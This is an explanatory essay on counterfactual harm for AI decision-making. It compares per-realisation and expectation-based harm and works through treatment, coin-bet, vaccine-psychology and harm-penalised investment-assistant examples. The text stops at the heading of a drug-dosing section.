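# Counterfactual harm in AI safety: comparing outcomes in each possible case or on average

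## Two ways to define the harm an action does

Counterfactual harm measures how much worse off an action leaves someone than some other action would have. It comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and builds on an older idea from moral philosophy and the law of injury. Researchers have since applied it to AI. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argued that a program that recommends treatments or manages money should weigh the harm it may do separately from the good, and they offered a formula for the harm.

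Harm becomes ambiguous when an action's results are uncertain. Suppose a new drug cures more patients than the old one but kills a few whom the old drug would have cured. The new drug does harm if we compare what would happen to each patient under the two drugs, but not if we compare the drugs' cure rates. Both definitions of harm can be stated precisely in mathematics, and statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about which one a doctor or an automated system should use.

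Doctors and drivers mostly manage without a definition of harm because they have an informal understanding of it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argued that autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, military drones and programs that look for tumours in brain scans lack this understanding, and so need a formal definition. That is less obviously true of today's language models, which learn much of the ordinary notion of harm from human writing. But when engineers train a system to maximise a score, harm counts only to the extent that the score includes it, so it has to be expressed as a number. Regulators have a related problem. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and the European Commission noted that stakeholders wanted a definition. A formula also allows outsiders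 to estimate harm. For example, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses an AI system's outward behaviour to derive bounds on the harm that the system's internal model predicts for its own decisions.

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent concepts.

### Better off without it

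Most of the formal work starts from the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which says that an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) describes harm as things going worse for someone than they otherwise would have. On this view, an outcome is a harm only in comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot has arguably harmed the winner, even though the remaining half is a good thing to have.

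In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, Feinberg (1986) asks what "harm" must mean in criminal law for John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may forbid only what harms other people to make sense. One possible definition is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than before. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) retells Feinberg's counterexample, in which kidnappers keep a model away from the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before, so she has suffered no harm under this definition, but she is a million dollars worse off than she would have been without the kidnapping.

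Feinberg's full analysis also required that the act be faulty and that it violate the victim's rights. Perry drops both conditions, arguing that fault bears on blame and legal liability, and that a person can harm another without it. The formulas proposed for AI systems have no fault condition either. "Harm" in this literature therefore depends on whether someone is made better or worse off, and a doctor can harm a patient without doing anything wrong.

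The account has problems with two kinds of case. In one of Feinberg's examples, a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition, but by less than she should have. The patient would have been worse off if she had done nothing, so on the simple comparison she benefited the patient. Feinberg suggested in a footnote that the comparison should perhaps be with what the doctor ought to have done. The other kind of case involves a back-up cause. Perry discusses a real lawsuit, *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned without the first fire, so on a plain reading, whoever lit that fire did the owner no harm. Perry, who defends the before-and-after test, thinks this is the wrong answer.

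Klocksiem lists five serious objections to the account, including back-up causes. The others are that it makes it hard to see how one can harm a person while benefiting her, that it handles acts which determine who will exist poorly, that it counts many harms where there is only one, and that it blurs the line between harming someone and failing to help. Klocksiem responds that the alternative we compare with depends on context, as it does for "would have" statements generally. The mathematical versions build this in by requiring the user to name the alternative before calculating.

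### Potential outcomes, causal models and the default

A headache is enough to introduce the tools. Ann wakes up with one and can take a pill or leave it.

Suppose a patient in pain could take a pill. Her *potential outcomes* are what would happen with the pill and what would happen without it, such as relief by noon and pain until evening. Only one of them will happen. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses the standard notation, in which Y(1) is a patient's survival on an experimental drug and Y(0) is the same patient's survival on the standard treatment. An all-knowing doctor would give the experimental drug to exactly those patients who would live with it and die without it, but real doctors can't do this because they observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

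What each action would lead to depends on things Ann does not know, such as the type of headache she has. A *realisation* is one complete setting of everything uncertain. If the type of headache is all that matters, then "Ann has the type that responds to the pill" is a realisation, and it fixes both of her potential outcomes. Some papers call this a noise state and others a context. (Readers who go to the originals should watch the word "context". Beckers and colleagues use it for a setting of the unknowns, whereas Richens and colleagues use it for what the decision-maker can already see, such as a medical history.)

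A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. Ann's model has one equation, under which she has relief by noon if her headache is mild, or if it is responsive and she takes the pill. The noise is the type of headache, which is mild with probability 50%, responsive with probability 20% and stubborn with probability 30%.

We can use such a model to work out what would have happened. If Ann skipped the pill and is still in pain at noon, her headache cannot have been mild, so it was either responsive (20 chances in 50) or stubborn (30 in 50). We then change "no pill" to "pill" in the equation, keep those revised odds for the noise, and recompute. The probability that the pill would have given her relief is 40%. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, describe this as the usual procedure with structural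 causal models, called abduction, action and prediction, and credit it to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The *default action* is the action we compare the chosen action with. For Ann, it is taking no pill. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when asking whether a medicine is harmful, and standard clinical policy when asking whether a doctor was negligent. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses the existing standard of care. The person asking about harm must choose the default, much as a trial designer must choose a control group, and people can disagree about the right choice.

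The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the difference in mean outcome between two actions among people who share the same observed features. In Ann's model, 70% of people like her get relief with the pill (the mild and the responsive cases) and 50% get relief without it, so the CATE is 20 percentage points. A randomised trial can estimate the CATE directly by comparing the average outcomes of two groups, without observing both outcomes for the same person.

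### Comparing first or averaging first

Let U(action) be Ann's utility, a number for how well off she is, under the chosen action in a given realisation, and let U(default) be her utility under the default in the same realisation. E[ ] stands for the average over all realisations, each weighted by its probability. The two definitions of harm are then:

Per-realisation harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

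Expectation-based harm = max(0, E[U(default)] − E[U(action)])

Per-realisation harm is the average, over all realisations, of how much worse off the action leaves the person than the default would have. Realisations in which she is as well off or better off count as zero. Expectation-based harm is her average utility under the default minus her average utility under the action, or zero if the action's average is higher.

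Richens and colleagues introduced the per-realisation formula under the name "counterfactual harm". *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies it to systems that learn by trial and error, and calls it the "harm value". The paper also defines a "harm rate", which is the probability that the action does worse than the alternative by any amount. The expectation-based definition goes back to ordinary decision theory, and Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) named it "interventionist harm" in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. Their version is a yes-or-no test in which a treatment is harmful for a patient if, given the features that bear on the decision, her expected utility is lower with it than without it. The formula above measures the size of that shortfall. When utility is just the outcome itself, the shortfall is the absolute value of a negative CATE.

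In planning, both per-realisation harm and expectation-based harm are averages over all realisations, because nobody who has yet to act knows which realisation is the true one. The per-realisation definition compares outcomes within each realisation and then averages the results, while the expectation-based definition averages the outcomes before comparing them. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, describe the same reversal in their own setting, where averaging over uncertainty comes before the comparison if potential outcomes are random and after it if they are fixed. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by what the utility depends on. A standard utility depends on the action and its outcome, while a counterfactual utility depends on the action and all the potential outcomes, including those that never happen. In both cases the decision-maker maximises expected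 utility.

The order matters because of the max. Call the loss in a given realisation D, so that D = U(default) − U(action), with a negative D meaning a gain. The function max(0, D) is flat for gains and rises for losses, which makes it convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average:

E[max(0, D)] ≥ max(0, E[D])

Per-realisation harm is therefore never smaller than expectation-based harm. One can check this without the theorem. In every realisation, max(0, D) is at least as large as both zero and D, so its average is at least as large as both zero and the average of D.

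How far apart can they be? Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, counting gains and writing zero for losses, and prove that

E[U(action)] − E[U(default)] = expected benefit − expected harm

where "harm" is the per-realisation kind. If the losses outweigh the gains, expectation-based harm is what remains of the losses after subtracting the gains. If the gains outweigh the losses, it is zero. A line of algebra then shows that the gap between the two measures equals the expected benefit or the expected harm, whichever is smaller. They agree exactly when the action never helps anyone or never hurts anyone. Ann's pill is an example: in no realisation does it make her headache worse, so both measures are zero.

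Sarvet and Stensrud give the version for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the share of patients a treatment kills, minus the share it saves, equals the rise in the death rate. The share killed is therefore at least as large as that rise, and it can be much larger. If a treatment raises mortality from 10% to 15%, it may have killed 5% of patients and saved none, or killed 12% and saved 7%. The two death rates would be the same in either case.

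### One coin or two

In one bet, the default pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The action also pays $100 on heads. Each is worth $50 on average, so the expectation-based harm is $50 − $50 = 0.

If both bets depend on the same coin toss, per-realisation harm is also zero, because the action and the default each give the person $100 on heads and nothing on tails.

If the outcome of the default depends on coin A and the outcome of the action depends on a separate coin B, there are four possible cases, each with probability one quarter.

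| Coin A | Coin B | Default pays | Action pays | Loss against the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Heads | Tails | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | Heads | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Tails | Tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The per-realisation harm is the average of the last column, $25. The expected benefit is also $25, from the row where coin A lands tails and coin B lands heads. The expectation-based harm is still zero, because each bet has an expected value of $50.

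Raising the action's payout does not remove the harm. Suppose it pays $110 if coin B lands heads. Its expected value is then $55, against $50 for the default, so a person who cares only about expected money should take it. Per-realisation harm is still $25, because she still forgoes $100 in the second row and does at least as well as under the default in the other rows. Expected benefit rises to $30, which exceeds the harm by $5. This difference equals the gain in expected value, as the theorem requires.

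The one-coin and two-coin cases differ in their *joint distribution of potential outcomes*, meaning how often each pair of outcomes occurs together. Long records of each bet alone would not reveal this difference, because in both cases the default and the action each pay $100 about half the time. Expectation-based harm can be calculated without the joint distribution, but per-realisation harm depends on it, and it is something researchers cannot observe directly in any experiment on people.

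Per-realisation harm is $25 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two $100 payouts. One shared toss has ρ = 1 and gives zero harm. Two separate coins have ρ = 0 and give $25. If the action pays on *tails* of coin A, so that it wins exactly when the default loses, ρ is −1 and the harm is $50. Park and colleagues built a general theory of counterfactuals around this range of correlations, in which the actual world and the imagined one can be independent, synchronised or anything in between. In a structural causal model, by contrast, the two worlds share all their noise by definition. Such a model can still represent both bets, since a modeller can write one noise variable for a single coin or two for a pair, but the choice is not always easy. For example, the action might be to toss the same physical coin a second later than the default would have. If the toss is truly a matter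 of chance, there may be no fact about whether the coin would have landed the same way. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers an account of counterfactuals that does not assume a deterministic world, and in a gamble with two separate chance devices it treats the potential outcomes as independent.

The same dependence appears with continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure or income. Li and colleagues give a formula for the harm rate when outcomes follow bell curves, but the analyst must assume the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. Suppose that the action is better than the alternative by 1 unit on average and that outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives a harm rate of about 13% if the correlation is 0.9 and about 36% if it is zero. The average advantage is the same in both cases, but individual differences are more widely spread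 around it when the correlation is zero. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of correlations, which seems the minimum an analyst should do.

### Before the event and after it

People can ask about harm after an act or before it. Courts mostly ask afterward whether a particular act harmed a particular person, and by how much. For a system choosing what to do, the question is how much harm to expect from an act it is considering.

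To answer the question about the past, Richens and colleagues fix what has been observed and average only over what remains unknown. If she chose the action in the two-coin bet with equal prizes and coin B came up tails, she won nothing. The default would have bet on coin A, which had an even chance of winning her $100, so the harm is half of $100, or $50. If someone then looks at coin A, the harm becomes $100 if it landed heads and zero if it landed tails. If coin B had come up heads, the harm would have been zero whatever coin A did. The harm forecast before the bet is the average of the amounts for tails and heads on coin B, half of $50 plus half of zero, which is the $25 in the table.

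Beckers and colleagues ask whether there was harm before asking how much, because the second question makes sense only once the first is answered. Their definition therefore works within a single realisation, and they treat probabilities separately. The counterfactual comparative account is also easiest to apply to a single realisation, as with Feinberg's kidnapped model and the owner of the burned house, to whom something has already happened. The account gives a verdict for each way things could turn out, but someone who has yet to act does not know how they will turn out. "Better off without it" could then mean that the harms worked out in each realisation are averaged, or that the affected person's prospects would be better without the act.

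Sarvet and Stensrud defend the comparison of prospects by drawing on existing medical practice. In medical ethics, doctors have long been answerable for the risks they impose, and the test is whether they met the standard of due care. Suppose trials find that a new treatment is as good on average as the old one. Doctors may then prescribe either. Some patients may well do worse on the new treatment than they would have done on the old, which is counterfactual harm, but a doctor who prescribed it would still have met the standard. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that if "first, do no harm" means keeping to that standard, the harm it forbids cannot simply be counterfactual harm. Their conclusion depends on that reading of the maxim. Someone who thinks it asks for more than due care, and who would choose the treatment that never leaves anyone worse off when two have the same average, can accept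 their account of medical practice and still want the per-realisation measure.

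## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues open their paper with an invented example of two treatments that have the same survival rate. Half the patients with some disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Each treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, so each has a CATE of 30 percentage points and an expectation-based harm of zero.

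Yet some of the people who die on treatment 2 would have lived without treatment, whereas nobody who dies on treatment 1 would have. To measure that difference, we need to know how many of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own.

### Three hidden traits

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model in which three traits determine whether a patient survives. She has a 50% chance of being robust, meaning that she recovers without treatment, a 40% chance of being resistant to treatment 1, and a 20% chance of being allergic to treatment 2. The traits are independent, and the doctor cannot see any of them. On treatment 1, she lives if she is robust or not resistant. On treatment 2, she lives unless she is allergic, whatever her other traits.

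Three yes-or-no traits make eight realisations. Out of 100 patients, the numbers in each are as follows.

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 24 | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Yes | Yes | No | 16 | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
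| No | No | No | 24 | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| No | Yes | No | 16 | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Twenty patients die under each treatment. Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. Per-realisation harm is then the share of patients who would live untreated but die on the treatment. No row contains such patients for treatment 1, so its harm is 0. Two rows do for treatment 2, with 6 and 4 patients, so its harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would die untreated, 40 compared with 30.

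The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the traits being independent. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would save 30 people and harm nobody, just like treatment 1. If only robust patients had it, the harm would be 0.2. Survival would be 80% in both cases, which is why we can't distinguish the two treatments using trial data. The harm of zero for treatment 1 is more secure because it follows from the premise that the treatment does nothing to patients it fails to cure.

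### Harm once the outcome is known

Richens and colleagues have a general formula for the harm of a past act, which the previous section worked out for the two-coin bet. If someone took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, and the possible outcomes can be listed, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(default would have led to y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(default, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default might have produced, weighted by how probable each one is given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

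A patient who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic. The allergy is independent of whether she was robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have lived untreated, and the harm to her is 0.5. For a patient who survives treatment 2, the harm is zero. The expected harm before treatment is therefore 20% × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table. A patient who dies on treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so the harm to her is zero.

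The expected benefit is calculated the same way. Half of those who survive treatment 2 would have died untreated, so its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Of the 80 who survive treatment 1, 50 were robust and 30 would have died without the drug, so the benefit to a survivor is 30/80 and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 30/80 = 0.3.

### Why expected utility is indifferent to harm

The difference between benefit and harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which is also their CATE. Theorem 1 of the paper, which the previous section used without proof, makes this general. In any one realisation, let G be the gain from the action, U(action) − U(default). The benefit is max(0, G) and the harm is max(0, −G). If G is positive, the benefit is G and the harm is zero. If G is negative, the benefit is zero and the harm is −G. Either way,

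max(0, G) − max(0, −G) = G

Averaging both sides over all realisations gives

expected benefit − expected harm = E[U(action)] − E[U(default)]

Each term on the right involves only one of the two potential outcomes, so the expression no longer depends on their joint distribution. The paper's proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave treatment 2 mainly to patients who looked strong, for example, the survival rate among its recipients would partly reflect their strength.

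If one action's expected benefit and expected harm both exceed another's by the same amount, the two actions have the same expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal extra benefit, and will prefer the more harmful action if the extra benefit is even slightly larger than the extra harm. For example, a third treatment might cure all 50 patients who would have died and kill 19 of the 50 who would have recovered. Its survival rate would be 81%, so a program that maximises survival would choose it over treatment 1, which kills nobody. Richens and colleagues propose that the program subtract an extra penalty for harm.

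### Who or what caused the death

Richens and colleagues argue that the choice between the treatments matters ethically, even though the same number of people survive, because the doctor causes the deaths in one case and the disease causes them in the other. They appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which they take to mean that a doctor's duty not to harm patients overrides the duty to benefit them. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, read the maxim more loosely, as requiring doctors to weigh the two duties against each other. If avoiding per-realisation harm always came first, a doctor could not give treatment 2 even when it was the only treatment available, and half the patients would die instead of a fifth. A finite penalty for harm, like the one Richens and colleagues propose, fits the looser reading.

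The maxim reflects a distinction that many moral philosophers draw between doing harm and allowing it, on which killing is worse than letting die. The formula captures this distinction through the choice of default. When the default is no treatment, leaving a patient untreated causes zero harm because the action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues accept this result for a bystander with no duty of care, who in their view fails to benefit the patient. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, they make treatment 1 the default. In their model, a patient who dies after that doctor does nothing had a 60% chance of responding to treatment 1, so the harm to her is 0.6.

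The formula does not quite measure what the argument about causes appeals to, however. Treatment 2 kills all 20 of the allergic patients, but only 10 of them count as harmed, since the other 10 would have died of the disease. If what matters is whether the doctor or the disease killed the patient, all 20 deaths should count. If what matters is whether the patient would have lived, 10 is right, but then the reason for caring cannot simply be that a doctor caused the death. (Under the rival definition that Beckers and colleagues proposed, treatment 1 does some harm too, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2.)

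### Do people prefer the treatment that harms nobody?

Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but they cite no evidence for this. The closest experiments are about vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents it completely but may have fatal side effects. The subjects ticked every death rate among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 per 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate up to 9. The subjects' average limit was about 5.5 per 10,000.

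In another version of the question, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so a vaccinated child could die only from the flu. The average limit rose to 7.1. Ten subjects accepted a higher death rate from the failing vaccine than from the one with side effects, and one did the reverse. The failing vaccine is like treatment 1 and the other is like treatment 2, so this comparison supports Richens and colleagues. But the limit for the failing vaccine was still well below 9, so much of the reluctance had nothing to do with the vaccine killing anyone. Answers were similar when subjects were asked whether they would support a law requiring vaccination (5.8 and 6.8).

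An earlier experiment in the same paper bears on the 10 allergic patients who would have died anyway. Ritov and Baron told subjects that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would otherwise have killed. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), this "sharply reduced" the reluctance to vaccinate. The vaccine still caused those deaths, so the subjects seem to have cared less about what killed a child than about whether the child would otherwise have lived. The per-realisation formula likewise compares what happened to each patient with what would otherwise have happened.

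Other researchers have asked people to choose between two protective products, which is more like choosing between two treatments than choosing whether to act. In *Safety First?*, Gershoff and Koehler (2011) studied products that occasionally cause the very harm they should prevent, such as air bags that kill. Consumers tended to accept less overall protection to remove a very small chance of such a "betrayal". This tendency was weaker when people chose for someone else, as a doctor does. In *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a survey experiment with 888 people in the United States, over a third were averse to betrayal. This aversion lowered acceptance of a vaccine by 8–26%, depending on who would be responsible for the betrayal.

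Courts have made a similar distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. As Ritov and Baron describe it, the Sabin polio vaccine occasionally caused polio but was safer overall than the Salk vaccine, which sometimes failed to prevent it. Courts held the maker of the Sabin vaccine liable for the cases it caused, and nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, puts the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was larger for judgments of blame than for decisions, which makes it harder to infer what doctors would choose. There is also some evidence from real decisions. For *Omission Bias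 and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that the mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist the vaccine.

The evidence on doctors is less one-sided than "systematically" implies. Ritov and Baron cite an earlier study in which a treatment carried a 15% risk of death and the untreated disease a 20% risk. In 13% of cases, subjects chose no treatment and explained that they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. The result was equally strong when they took the part of a physician, but in the other 87% of cases they did not respond this way. Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues questioned real physicians about drugs that prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. On average, the physicians would accept at most 10.3 extra bleeds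 per 100 patients over two years from warfarin, while patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can lead to strokes, would accept 17.4. This difference is consistent with physicians being especially reluctant to cause harm, but they may instead have thought bleeds worse, or strokes less bad, than the patients did.

*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, a review of how doctors prescribe, lists both omission bias and its opposite, commission bias, a tendency to act when it would be better to hold back. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* links commission bias among surgeons to direct harm to patients. Neither bias predicts how a doctor would choose between two treatments, since giving either one is an act. Many people have the preference that Richens and colleagues describe, but nobody seems to have shown that doctors as a group share it.

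### The case for counting only survival

Ritov and Baron think that preferring treatment 1 is a mistake, even if every doctor prefers it. Suppose you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance picks the victims from the same population in both cases. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Following a principle against acting would therefore result in more deaths. Ritov and Baron argue that intuition cannot justify such a principle, because the reliability of that intuition is in dispute. They also reject the greater regret a person feels after killing someone as a justification, because the decision-maker feels the regret while other people die.

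They think the distinction between acts and omissions has some value, because people who cause harm by acting usually intend it more, and know more about what they are doing, than people who let it happen. But it is a mistake to apply the rule where those differences are absent. A doctor choosing between treatments 1 and 2 has the same knowledge and the same good intentions in both cases.

Some of the experimental results also look more like confusion than principle. Ritov and Baron told subjects that all the deaths from the vaccine would occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, and that no test for susceptibility was available. The overall risk to a child was unchanged, but the average limit for vaccinating fell from 5.5 to 4.4, and to 3.2 when the description also attributed the susceptibility to a chemical in the body. The allergy to treatment 2 is a similar hidden trait.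 People might therefore dislike treatment 2 partly because they know what determines who will die, even though the doctor cannot use that information.

The weight that people put on harm is also unstable. The answers to the first question imply that one death caused by the vaccine counts for about as much as 1.8 deaths from flu. In a later experiment, 40 subjects said how deadly a flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. For a vaccine that kills 10 in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584 flu deaths per 100,000, a ratio of more than 250 to 1. For one that kills 1,000 in 100,000, the average was 10,693, a ratio of about 11 to 1. A few extreme answers may have inflated these averages, but an engineer would still struggle to derive a single harm penalty from human preferences like these.

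Baron and Ritov suggest one explanation, *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. People may treat doing nothing as the reference point, and so count deaths from the vaccine as losses and deaths it prevents as gains. A penalty on per-realisation harm has the same structure, with the default as the reference point, so a critic could say that it builds the bias into the machine. But Baron and Ritov call the pattern a bias because it keeps people from achieving their goals, which assumes that the goal is to minimise deaths. Choosing treatment 1 is consistent with the goals of someone who also aims not to kill people who would otherwise live.

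Some researchers have defended this preference. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, rejected the view that aversion to betrayal comes from misapplying a moral rule of thumb. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccine studies had shown either a preference for omissions or a bias.

The objection about lives lost also doesn't apply to the original example, because both treatments leave 20 of 100 patients dead. A doctor who uses harm only to break ties can choose treatment 1 without lowering the survival rate. The survival rate can fall once harm has a weight of its own. Treatment 2 saves 40 patients and kills 10, so with the ratio of 1.8 it scores 40 − 1.8 × 10 = 22. A harmless treatment that saved 23 people would score higher, although its survival rate would be 73% and seven more patients in every hundred would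 die.

Scauda and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require a population-wide policy to harm nobody, and very difficult to say whether possible harm to individuals justifies withholding a treatment that helps on average. Their method instead maximises the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm below a chosen limit. If the limit doesn't allow everyone to switch to the better treatment, the groups with the most to gain per unit of possible harm switch first.

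## An investment assistant and a drug dose: acting on a penalty for harm

To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues change the score it maximises. Their *harm-penalised utility* is

V = U − λh

where U is the user's utility, h is the per-realisation harm of the action given what happened, and λ is the *harm aversion*. The agent works out expected utility minus λ times expected harm for each action, and takes the action with the highest result.

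Because expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility, this is the same as maximising

expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

so the agent will accept one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. With λ = 0 it is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. The ratio of 1.8 from the vaccine experiments corresponds to λ = 0.8. In the two-treatment example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ is enough to make the agent choose treatment 1.

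### Managing Alice's investment

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk, which investors have done for decades. Richens and colleagues show the difference with an invented example. Alice invests $80 and expects a return that follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, and therefore the return, by any number K from 0 to 20. It can also make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

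| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058.3 | $158.3 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $30.7 | $50.7 |

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises expected return minus β times the variance, where β is the weight it gives to risk. Whatever the value of β, this assistant never takes the free $10. Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000βK², which is highest at K = 1/(200β), where it equals 1/(4β). The trade with the free $10 scores 110 − 10,000β, and cancelling scores 80. Multiplying scores highest when β is below 0.003125, and cancelling scores highest when β is above that. At β = 0.003125 both score 80, and the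 trade with the free $10 scores 78.75.

The variance penalty counts market fluctuations against the assistant, even though they would have happened anyway. Cancelling the investment lowers the penalty by removing a risk that Alice chose to take, while the trade leaves that risk unchanged. With the figures Richens and colleagues use, the risk-averse assistant never chooses the trade, but it would for some values of β if the trade added more than $11.25. They also write that this assistant will reduce Alice's investment, but with their figures it never goes below K = 1.6 before it switches to cancelling.

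To find what a harm-averse assistant does, we need the expected harm of each option. Theorem 5 of the paper gives a formula for outcomes that follow a bell curve, provided that one noise variable drives the outcome under every action. Let ΔU be the action's expected utility minus the default's, and let Δσ be the difference between their standard deviations. Then

E[h] = |Δσ| φ(z) − ΔU Φ(−z), where z = ΔU / |Δσ|

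Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under it to the left of −z. The paper writes the same formula with the error function. The formula follows because the gain over the default in each realisation is ΔU plus Δσ times the noise, so the gain also follows a bell curve. The harm is the average loss, counting any gain as zero.

For K above 1, ΔU and |Δσ| both equal 100(K − 1), so z = 1 and the harm is 100(K − 1) × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about $8.33 × (K − 1). Multiplying the stake hurts Alice only if her return would have been negative, which has a 16% chance. For cancelling, ΔU = −20 and |Δσ| = 100, so the harm is $39.1 + $11.6 = $50.7, mostly from the good years that Alice would miss.

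For K below 1, the harm is about $108.3 × (1 − K). The paper's appendix has 59.9 instead of 108.3 because it subtracts 24.2 from 84.1 where it should add them. The corrected figure agrees with the harm-benefit theorem. Reducing K lowers the expected return by $100 per unit, which must equal the harm of $108.3 minus the benefit of $8.3. The mistake doesn't change which option is best.

Multiplying by K scores 100K − 8.33λ(K − 1) for K above 1. This score is linear in K, so the best choice is at one end of the range. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158.3λ, which is more than the 110 for the free $10 trade until λ reaches about 11.9. Above that, the assistant takes the trade. Canceling scores 80 − 50.7λ, which is always less than 110, so the assistant never cancels.

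The harm-averse assistant handles the trade sensibly, but it is not cautious. With λ = 10, it requires $11 of benefit for each dollar of harm, yet it still multiplies the stake by 20 because that option offers $13 per dollar of harm. Alice then has a 16% chance of a loss averaging about $1,050 on an $80 investment. As λ rises, the harm-averse assistant switches abruptly from the largest possible gamble to none. The risk-averse assistant instead reduces K gradually over most of the range, because variance grows with the square of K.

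The jump happens because the penalty is proportional to the loss, so one loss of $2,000 counts the same as twenty losses of $100. People don't seem to weigh shortfalls this way. Koch and colleagues connect harm aversion with regret theory, in which people lose utility when the option they rejected would have paid more. In the experiments they discuss, most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Nobody who maximises the expected utility of money alone would make both choices. A regret term can explain them if it grows much faster than the shortfall. The choices can't be explained by a penalty proportional to the dollars lost, because if each bet is compared with the other, the 80% chance of $4,000 beats the sure $3,000 however large λ is.

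Richens and colleagues allow U to be any utility function, so U can include Alice's dislike of large losses, while λ covers losses that the assistant causes. A sensible assistant would probably need to account for both.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

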